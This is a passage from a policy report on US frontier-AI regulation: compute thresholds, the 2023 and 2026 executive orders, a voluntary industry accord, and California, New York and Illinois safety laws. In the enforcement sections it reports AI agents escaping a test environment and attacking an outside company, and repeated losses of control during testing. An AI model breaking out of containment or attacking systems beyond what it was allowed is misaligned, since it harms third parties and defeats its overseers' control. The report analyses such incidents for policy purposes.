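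A capability test's main advantage is that it can measure the danger directly. A small model that is very good at breaking into computers would qualify even if it cost very little to train. But the June 2026 test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was much better at biology than at hacking might not qualify. A test can also only be run on a model that already exists, so the result comes too late for rules that apply before training, such as advance notice of a large run.

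Capability triggers can also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one brings new duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. A regulator can reduce the problem by running its own tests, but under a voluntary scheme it can test only the models that developers choose to submit.

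Open-weight models are an exception, since the NSA could download one and test it without asking. The order doesn't appear to forbid this. But its framework offers access before release, which would be pointless for a model anyone can already download.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing body, define frontier models by their relevant capabilities and keep the definition up to date. If a compulsory rule used that definition, regulators would need the power to test models whose developers had not volunteered them.

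### Five developers under three tests

The five developers in this table are invented, and all offer their models in the EU, California and New York. The EU column covers only the systemic-risk category.

| Developer | EU | California and New York | June 2026 federal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US laboratory: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, $20 billion in revenue | Covered | Covered, with the heavier duties | Probably qualifies, if it takes part |
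| Chinese open-weight firm: 6 × 10^24 FLOP, $300 million in revenue | Escapes, unless the Commission designates its model | Escapes | Escapes in practice |
| Foreign state institute: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, no revenue | Covered | Escapes | Escapes in practice |
| US start-up: 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, $40 million in revenue | Covered | Covered, with the lighter duties | Depends on its cyber score, if it takes part |
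| US company that fine-tunes the Chinese firm's model to find software flaws: 10^23 FLOP added, $2 billion in revenue | Escapes, unless the Commission designates its model | Escapes | May qualify, if it takes part |

The Chinese firm and the fine-tuning company escape every compulsory test unless the Commission steps in. The fine-tuning company is more worrying because its model might be the best of the five at breaking into computers. Its revenue is four times the states' threshold, but the states' rules still don't cover it because the combined compute of the original model and the fine-tuning is far below 10^26. Only the federal test is designed to detect this danger, and the company can decline to take it.

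The American laws do not cover the state institute because its model was trained with more than 10^25 operations but fewer than 10^26, the threshold in those laws. If the institute trained a model with five times as much compute, it would reach that threshold, but without revenue it would have only the lighter duties. A spending threshold of $1 billion would cover the large laboratory and probably none of the others.

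## The 2023 US executive order and the orders that followed

The American threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the first federal rule that required developers to report on models they were still building. The order took effect on 30 October 2023 and lasted until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. No court had struck it down, and Congress had never voted on it. The measures Trump has since adopted for frontier developers rely mostly on their consent.

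### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." Such a model had to be general-purpose, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious security risk. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

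Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the training process from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them. They had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and explain what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

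These duties were mild. The order set no standard that a model had to meet, so a company whose model did alarmingly well on tests of weapons design could release it after reporting the results. Apparently, a company that had run no tests did not have to submit any results.

It takes judgement to decide whether a model fits a definition based on abilities, so the order set numerical thresholds to use until the Commerce Department could write its own. The last column of this table uses the same assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chips as earlier sections (8-bit arithmetic, with chips running at 40 per cent of full speed during training).

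| What a company had or planned | Trigger | Roughly what that takes |
|---|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations | 15,000 H100s for 100 days |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | 15 H100s for 100 days |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second | 50,000 H100s |

Biological sequences are the strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins. Models trained on them are usually much smaller than chatbots but might help someone design a dangerous virus, so the order set their trigger a thousand times lower. The cluster trigger applied to anyone who acquired or possessed the hardware, even if they never trained a model. They had to report each cluster's location and computing power, so the government could learn who could train a frontier model before anyone trained one.

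Part of section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that rented their computers to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. The companies would also have had to collect such reports from foreign resellers of their services. The rules would not have covered a Chinese developer that used its own chips.

### The Defense Production Act

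A president needs a statute to impose duties on private companies. Biden relied on a law about international economic emergencies for the rules on foreign cloud customers, and on the Defense Production Act for the reports from developers. President Truman signed that Act in 1950 to help American industry supply the Korean War. It lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and pay companies to expand production. It also lets the president require information from companies, and the reporting requirement in section 4.2 depended on this power.

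Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that Biden stretched the Act too far. She cites its stated aim, which is to secure the materials and technology that national defence needs, and its past uses. Eisenhower used it to stockpile minerals, Ford to speed up the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline, and Trump to obtain ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. These uses all concerned physical goods, whereas Biden's order collected information about models that might become dangerous.

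Mehra concedes that the Act's information-gathering power is a plausible basis for the reports. But the president may use that power only as far as is "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the Act or to study what an industry can supply. Biden's order also had aims that have little to do with defence production, such as preventing discrimination and fraud.

Her argument seems weaker against section 4.2 than against the order as a whole. That section was about weapons, hacking and theft, and it cited the protection of critical infrastructure, which Congress added to the Act's definition of national defence after the attacks of September 2001. The Commerce Department had used the information power for decades to survey industries that supply the military. But most of those surveys were one-off studies, and the order required AI developers to report "on an ongoing basis". A court might have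 accepted this as a long industry study or rejected it as disguised regulation.

Developers had more reason to challenge the order after June 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. No court ruled on the order's legality before it ended, so it remains unsettled whether a future president could use the Act in this way.

Even without a lawsuit, the Act was a weak basis for a permanent rule. The maximum penalty for refusing to provide information is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, though the prison term might worry its executives. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed them. Mehra notes that Congress had let the Act lapse before, in September 1990, so it was not in force during the Gulf War.

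### What agencies did under the order

The Commerce Department's 90-day deadline to require reports from AI developers fell on 28 January 2024. The next day, the White House announced that the department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report their safety test results and other information. It published neither the reports nor the companies' names, so outsiders can't tell how many developers complied or whether officials learned anything new.

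The department collected these first reports through a survey and proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. The rule would have required American companies to disclose every quarter any large cluster and any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months, and to answer the department's questions within 30 days. The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster, raising the minimum speed of the network between its machines from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, close to the twelve developers counted above 10^25 operations in mid-2025. It never issued a final rule.

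The Commerce Department proposed the rule on foreign cloud customers in January 2024 but had not finalized it when the order ended a year later.

The order gave NIST 270 days to publish guidance on generative AI. NIST met the deadline on 26 July 2024 with documents on managing risk and writing secure software. It also published a draft on how developers could prevent the misuse of dual-use models.

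The government announced an AI safety institute within NIST two days after Biden signed the order, although the order's text did not mention one. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release. That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Although voluntary, the agreements gave the government direct access to unreleased models, which the compulsory reports did not.

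### The revocation and what remained

On his first day back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked a long list of orders, including Biden's Executive Order 14110. Three days later he set out his own policy in Executive Order 14179. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI. The effects of the review varied widely between programmes.

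| Work under Executive Order 14110 | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on models and clusters | Lapsed | The Commerce Department stopped requiring them under the order |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Lapsed | The department never finished it |
| AI Safety and Security Board, a panel advising the Department of Homeland Security | Lapsed | The department dismissed the members of its advisory committees |
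| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | Rewritten | The White House replaced them in April 2025, but kept the post of chief AI officer in each agency |
| US AI Safety Institute | Rewritten | The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it a new mission |
| NIST's guidance on generative AI | Survived | NIST kept it available |
| Voluntary testing of new models | Survived | CAISI continued it and signed agreements with more developers |
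| Shared computing for academic researchers | Survived | The National Science Foundation kept its pilot programme running |

Announcing CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre was to be industry's main contact for voluntary testing and to examine both American and foreign models. The new name dropped the word "safety", but the centre's work still included tests of cyber and biological abilities. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a compliance consultancy, counted five frontier developers with CAISI testing agreements by May 2026, up from two under Biden.

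No publicly known general model had crossed 10^26 operations when Trump revoked the order, but the reporting requirement also covered developers that intended to build such a model and owners of large enough computing clusters. Four weeks after the revocation, xAI released Grok-3, with an estimated training compute of more than four times the threshold, so the company must have done most of the training while the order was in force. At least one protein model, EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, released in June 2024, had passed the much lower threshold for biological models. The company put the model's training compute at about 10^24 operations.

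The timing still greatly reduced what the government could learn. The reports would have become more valuable in 2025, when several developers approached or crossed the threshold, but the government had already stopped asking for them.

### Why the order was fragile

The order's most obvious weakness was that a later president could revoke it without giving notice or reasons. Trump had promised during his campaign to do so, so after he won the November 2024 election, developers had little reason to spend money preparing for the quarterly reports. In January 2025, Mehra was unsure only whether he would repeal the whole order and how soon.

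The reporting duty also depended on the Defense Production Act, which would have left it vulnerable even if Biden's party had won the 2024 election. A developer could have challenged this use of the Act in court, or waited to see whether Congress renewed the Act. Congress could have removed both risks by passing a short statute on AI reporting.

A final reporting rule would have been harder to undo than the order. To repeal a rule, an agency normally has to propose the repeal, consider public comments and give reasons that a court will accept, which can take a year or more. But the Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose the rule, and Trump returned to office about four months later.

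Finishing the rule in those four months might not have saved it. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can, with a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature, cancel rules that agencies completed late in the previous Congress. The agency cannot then issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law. If the department had finished the reporting rule in December 2024, the Republican Congress could have canceled it and blocked later administrations from bringing it back. To avoid this, the department would have needed to finish by about the middle of 2024.

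The order also provided no funding, since only Congress can appropriate money. Congress allowed the new safety institute up to $10 million in 2024, a small sum for a body competing with frontier developers for staff. More money would have helped the institute test models, but it would not have kept the reports compulsory.

Finally, the order created no duty that could continue after it was revoked in January 2025. Developers could then stop reporting, and they did not have to submit a final report on the models they were training at the time. An order's requirements can last longer if agencies turn them into regulations or write them into long contracts with developers. The Commerce Department tried to put the reporting requirement into a regulation but did not finish the rule.

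The Commerce Department kept its older power to survey industries under the Defense Production Act, as long as Congress renewed the Act, but it was no longer instructed to use that power on AI developers. A future president could therefore bring back something like the 2024 survey within months, and the next president could stop it again.

### How long executive orders last

Trump revoked 91 of Biden's executive orders in January and February 2025, 67 of them through Executive Order 14148, according to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*. Biden had set the previous record by revoking 42 of Trump's orders in his first 100 days.

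The difference between these counts is even larger as a share of the orders each president signed. About four fifths of the 220 orders Trump signed in his first term were still in force after Biden's first 100 days, whereas Trump revoked more than half of Biden's 162 orders in under six weeks. Lawfare reports that some commentators call this exchange "unilateral pingpong". Two changes of government are too few to establish a trend, but regulators planning for 2029 would be unwise to assume that an order will remain in force after the president who signed it leaves office.

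In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower studied executive orders going back to the 1930s. She found that an order is more likely to be revoked when the sitting president's views are far from those of the president who issued it. An order's survival therefore depends on how much its subject divides the parties, as well as on its legal form.

Trump signed two executive orders on AI in his first term, in 2019 and 2020. According to Mehra, one told agencies to prioritize AI research, and the other set principles for the government's own use of AI. Biden left both in place. Neither imposed duties on private developers, whereas Biden's 2023 order imposed reporting duties on them, which Trump removed in 2025.

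Defenders of executive orders can point to their speed. The Commerce Department was collecting reports three months after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, sooner than any legislature could have acted on a subject this new. Agencies also hired staff, wrote guidance and built relationships with developers, and much of this survived the revocation. California and New York laws still use the order's 10^26 threshold. When Trump's officials later wanted a testing body, they renamed one that might not have existed without the order.

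This defence is persuasive for institutions but much less so for rules. Biden's order gave his successor better tools for overseeing AI but did not oblige him to use them. The new administration kept mostly the programmes it had its own reasons to want, such as technical standards and tests that developers had agreed to. It dropped the compulsory reports, which developers might not have provided voluntarily.

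### The order of June 2026

By spring 2026, the Trump administration had its own reasons to examine models before their release. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic initially limited access to about 50 organisations. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of debate between officials who worried about such abilities and others who opposed anything resembling regulation.

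On 21 May, Trump shelved a draft order that would have given the government 90 days to review each model. Tech Jacks Solutions describes this review as mandatory, while Tom's Hardware mentions compulsory review only in an early, unsigned version. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, gives the government at most 30 days, and participation is voluntary.

The order's text in the Federal Register gives no authority for mandatory licensing, so an agency that wanted to make the reviews compulsory would need authority from elsewhere. The order makes the Treasury, the NSA and the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency responsible for designing the framework. NIST has only a consulting role, and the section on the framework does not mention CAISI, even though CAISI already had testing agreements with developers. CAISI, which grew out of Biden's order, survived, but Trump put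 other agencies in charge of his main programme for frontier models.

The framework was due by 1 August, and the White House announced on 3 August that it was ready. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying that it "was complete by the deadline", but outsiders could not check this. The order classified only the cyber test and its threshold, yet the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

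Much of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about a White House meeting on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they reportedly asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

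If these reports are accurate, the unpublished framework is narrower than the published order, which did not exclude open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the framework expressly avoids restricting open models after their release. This leaves out the strongest Chinese models, whose developers would have had little reason to volunteer anyway. An American developer could also avoid review by publishing its weights, although it would then lose much of the income from selling access.

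Submitting nearly finished models protects companies' secrets and lets officials test something close to the real product. But by then a developer may have used the model internally for months. Some of the 2026 incidents in which models broke into outside systems happened during testing before release, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent them.

The large developers seem willing to take part. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement. Some had started earlier. Forlini's *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to a cyber model the same month.

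Companies may have felt some pressure to cooperate. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, the Department of Defense labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. The order also lets officials help choose the "trusted partners" that receive a model early, but sets no criteria. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. A compulsory rule with published criteria would better protect developers from favouritism, because they could challenge a decision in court.

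The June order avoids several of the 2023 order's weaknesses by requiring less of developers. Because participation is voluntary, it needs no borrowed legal authority over private companies and no new regulation. But a later president can revoke it just as easily, it depends on funding from Congress, and developers can stop taking part at any time. It will probably last as long as the government and the leading companies both find early access useful, which could be longer than Biden's reporting rules lasted.

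### The White House Accord

In September 2026, after several more incidents, the administration turned to promises from the companies. Six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but no foreign developer did. Five of the signatories are, or own, the companies that Epoch AI estimated were the largest users of AI computing power at the end of 2025. The sixth, Nvidia, sells chips to most of them.

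Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the internal controls the companies promised. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, both during training and after release. It must also prevent its models from hacking or otherwise gaining unintended access to other systems.

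The accord therefore applies earlier in development than the June framework, including during training and internal testing. But the internal team and the outside auditor report to a committee of the company's board, whereas under the 2023 order companies reported their results to the government.

| | Executive Order 14110 | Executive Order 14409 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
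| What developers do | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Give the government up to 30 days with a model before other partners get it | Monitor models and submit to internal and outside checks |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | No | No |
| Who is covered | Developers and cluster owners above the compute triggers | Developers that volunteer a qualifying model | Six signatories |
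| Who receives the results | The Commerce Department | Several federal agencies | A committee of the company's board |
| Are the terms public? | Yes | Only in outline | Yes |
| Who can end it | The president | The president | Any signatory, for itself |

The accord's value will depend heavily on the standards that auditors apply, and the signatories are to meet regularly to write those standards themselves. Financial auditing is a discouraging precedent. The American accounting profession largely supervised its own audits until the Enron and WorldCom scandals, and in 2002 Congress created a public board to set auditing standards and inspect the auditors. An AI auditor has a similar conflict of interest when its client pays it and helps write the standards.

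Outsiders can check whether the companies meet the dates that officials and the signatories set on 3 December, such as the end of the year for hiring an auditor. But the companies only "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. A company could also meet every date and still have weak controls.

Cooperation on standards carries a legal risk too. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to compel reports, could protect developers that cooperate on safety, because it lets the government approve voluntary agreements among companies that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Crowell & Moring do not mention any use of the Act for the accord.

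The accord leaves open whether its terms should become law, saying only that this may make sense "over time". The Biden administration moved from voluntary commitments in July and September 2023 to compulsory reports in January 2024. The Trump administration has so far moved in the opposite direction, from a possible mandatory review in May 2026 to company self-policing in September 2026.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the FTC

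Trump instructed agencies to write "super intelligence" in Executive Order 14434, which he signed on the day of the accord. The order also gave officials 60 days to draft a legal definition of super intelligence for Congress. This provision could matter more to developers than the change of vocabulary, because a new definition, if Congress adopted it, could change which systems existing federal AI laws cover.

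Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that they will also examine how the government learns about AI incidents and how it could respond better with its existing powers.

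Trump had promised a force modelled on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Congress created the Space Force by statute in 2019 as a branch of the military with its own budget. The Super Intelligence Force, by contrast, is a task force of officials who already have other jobs, and a president could dissolve it quickly. It can recommend that Congress require developers to report incidents, but it cannot impose that requirement itself.

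Clayton's priorities suggest he may not recommend much regulation. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, adding that falling behind would increase the danger from America's adversaries. In the race models, this reasoning is dangerous because a country that greatly fears a rival's success has more reason to accept risks of its own. A report from his group could still lead to better information about incidents, which would not require any developer to slow down.

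The Justice Department has set up a task force to work with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and advise on rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It also takes over the work of an AI task force that the department announced in January 2026, a month after Trump's order against state AI laws. Its stated targets are people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents and fraudsters. Prosecuting them may deter some attacks but doesn't require developers to test their models.

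The FTC has stronger legal powers than any of these groups. On 30 September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can order companies to produce documents and answer questions, and it used this power in January 2024 to study investments and partnerships involving OpenAI and Anthropic. It can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its safety controls, the FTC could treat the claim as deception. A voluntary promise under the accord could therefore gain some legal force.

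But the FTC has no general power to license models or to require tests before their release. It usually acts after a company has misled or harmed someone, and a case can take years. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also has two roles that may conflict, since he is investigating the same companies whose leadership in AI the Super Intelligence Force is supposed to protect. The FTC's powers come from a statute, so they would remain even if every order described here were revoked, although a new chairman could close the investigation.

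## US state laws and the bills in Congress

Federal programmes for frontier models are currently voluntary for developers, but three states have passed binding laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three are statutes, so a new governor can't revoke them without the legislature.

### From SB 1047 to three state laws

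California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a way to shut down their models, and it would have clarified their legal liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Several of those developers fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of experts for a report, which Bommasani and colleagues published in 2025. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used its recommendations to expand a different bill, SB 53, as his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes.

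SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A developer chooses its own safety standards, and no official has to approve them. But a large developer must follow any safety framework it publishes, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, summarised the duty for Fortune (2026) as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

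New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which is closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard for reporting on safety and serious incidents.

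### What the laws require

In California and New York, large developers are those with more than $500 million in revenue. The table's sources are the law firm Jenner & Block for California, Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) for New York, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* for all three states. A dash means that The Paypers' comparison does not give that detail of the Illinois law.

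| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers publish | A report on each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework | The same | Similar documents |
| What they report to the state | Critical safety incidents; large developers also summarise the risks of using models internally | The same, and large developers must register | Critical safety incidents |
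| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | — |
| Who enforces | The attorney general | The attorney general and DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services | — |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | — |
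| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Required |

The duty to submit summaries on internal use could be the most valuable of these. Large developers in New York have to submit them every three months, so officials should learn about risks from unreleased models.

The laws cover only very large harms. New York defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in certain ways, such as by helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

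The penalties are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026 was $30 billion, or about $1 million every 18 minutes. A fine might still hurt a company by bringing bad publicity or helping people who are suing it.

### Auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) explains that SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. California doesn't yet require frontier developers to hire a verification organisation or an auditor.

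Illinois requires audits that check whether AI developers comply with safety requirements. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to require them. Where developers must follow a framework they wrote themselves, a company with a weak framework could pass the audit easily.

Auditors also depend on the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the work continues. A panel of four experts appointed by Newsom proposed a remedy on 18 November 2026. The state would license auditors and could revoke their licences, and officials might assign an auditor to each developer, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic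 releases*.

The panel also recommended a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents and mandatory independent testing against state safety standards. Officials could order an emergency shutdown if a developer refused to contain a dangerous system, though this would not work on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Officials could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors without human input.

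Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom wants the legislature to pass these measures before he leaves office. Legislators return on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, so the proposals could still pass if legislators miss the deadline.

### Enforcement so far

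California had not publicly announced a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, although the Midas Project had twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. In February, it claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish promised assessments of risks such as loss of control for its Astra models.

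In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. It was the worst known incident of the year, but California said it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Developers have to report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, according to CalMatters. New York's law, which sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, would probably not have covered the attack either, because its definition of a critical incident also requires death or bodily injury when a developer loses control of a model.

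California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November under older laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance. It states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

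The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, a small fraction of SB 53's maximum. But California courts can count each person a company misled as a separate violation, so the total could be large. Bonta also wants an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

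Bonta could sue under general law without a new statute, but only after the attack, and he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public statements and redacted messages. Under a broader reporting duty, the state would have learned of many of the 80 incidents as they happened. OpenAI now supports part of such a duty. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring, during training and testing, for incidents in which a model could bypass an outsider's security.

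How well the reporting duties have worked is harder to judge because California keeps incident reports confidential, though it must publish anonymised totals each year from 2027. New York also exempts the reports from its public-records law, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Confidentiality can encourage companies to be frank, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials act on the reports.

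New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. The state had not publicly named any registered developers by early December. To prepare for enforcement, it has also created a unit in the attorney general's office and a $55 million research centre at Binghamton University that will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks.

### Developers in other states and countries

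New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, wherever the developer has its headquarters, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. SB 53 has no such limit, and its definition of a frontier developer does not mention where the company is located, trains its models or has customers.

California cannot regulate every AI developer in the world. Under the US Constitution, a state's courts can hear a case against an outside company only if the company has enough connection with the state. California's courts also presume that the legislature did not mean to regulate conduct that takes place entirely outside the state. These limits hardly affect the largest American developers, which have offices or customers in California, but they matter much more for a foreign company that publishes a model and sells nothing there.

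States can impose conditions on goods from elsewhere. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. A developer that sells access to its model in California is in a similar position to the out-of-state pig farmers. The comparison is weaker for a company that gives its model weights away.

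Most foreign open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, fall outside both laws because they were trained with far fewer than the threshold of 10^26 operations. If a later Chinese model crossed that threshold and a bank in Manhattan downloaded the weights and ran them on its own computers, the model would be operating partly in New York. The state could then plausibly claim that the RAISE Act applies to the model's developer.

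Collecting a fine from a foreign developer could be difficult. New York could seize the American property of a company such as Alibaba, which sells cloud services in the United States, but a developer without American property could ignore the judgment, since courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. The state couldn't fine the bank instead, because the duties apply to developers. It's unclear whether the bank would become a developer if it fine-tuned the model. New York adds the compute used for modifications to the original total, but a court might hesitate to hold a company responsible for training that someone else did.

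State laws are much easier to enforce against the leading American companies than against the foreign developers a few months behind them. A federal statute would cover more of the American market, but it would also be hard to enforce against a company that releases a free model and does no business in the United States.

### The federal attempt to displace state laws

The main threat to the state laws is pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a large budget bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Supporters then tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose this, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta,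 Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and the attempt also failed.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". In it, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law that would displace them. He also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. By June 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the administration's campaign as stalled in the courts.

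An executive order can't repeal a state law because the Constitution puts only itself, federal statutes and treaties above state law. A federal agency's regulation can displace state law too, but only if Congress has given the agency the power to make it. The president can tell officials to sue a state or to withhold money where a statute allows it. Companies have to obey the state law until a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

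The administration's best-known test case concerns Colorado's law on algorithmic decisions. xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, claiming that the law was unconstitutional (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). The Justice Department later intervened on xAI's side. To win, the department had to show that the law conflicted with the Constitution or a federal statute, not just with Trump's order.

A ruling on Colorado's law might have little effect on SB 53, because the two laws impose very different duties. xAI's challenge to AB 2013, the case that gives Simpson's article its title, is more relevant to SB 53. AB 2013 is a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. SB 53 also depends on compulsory publication, so a broad ruling that a state can't force AI companies to disclose such information could weaken it.

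### The bills in Congress

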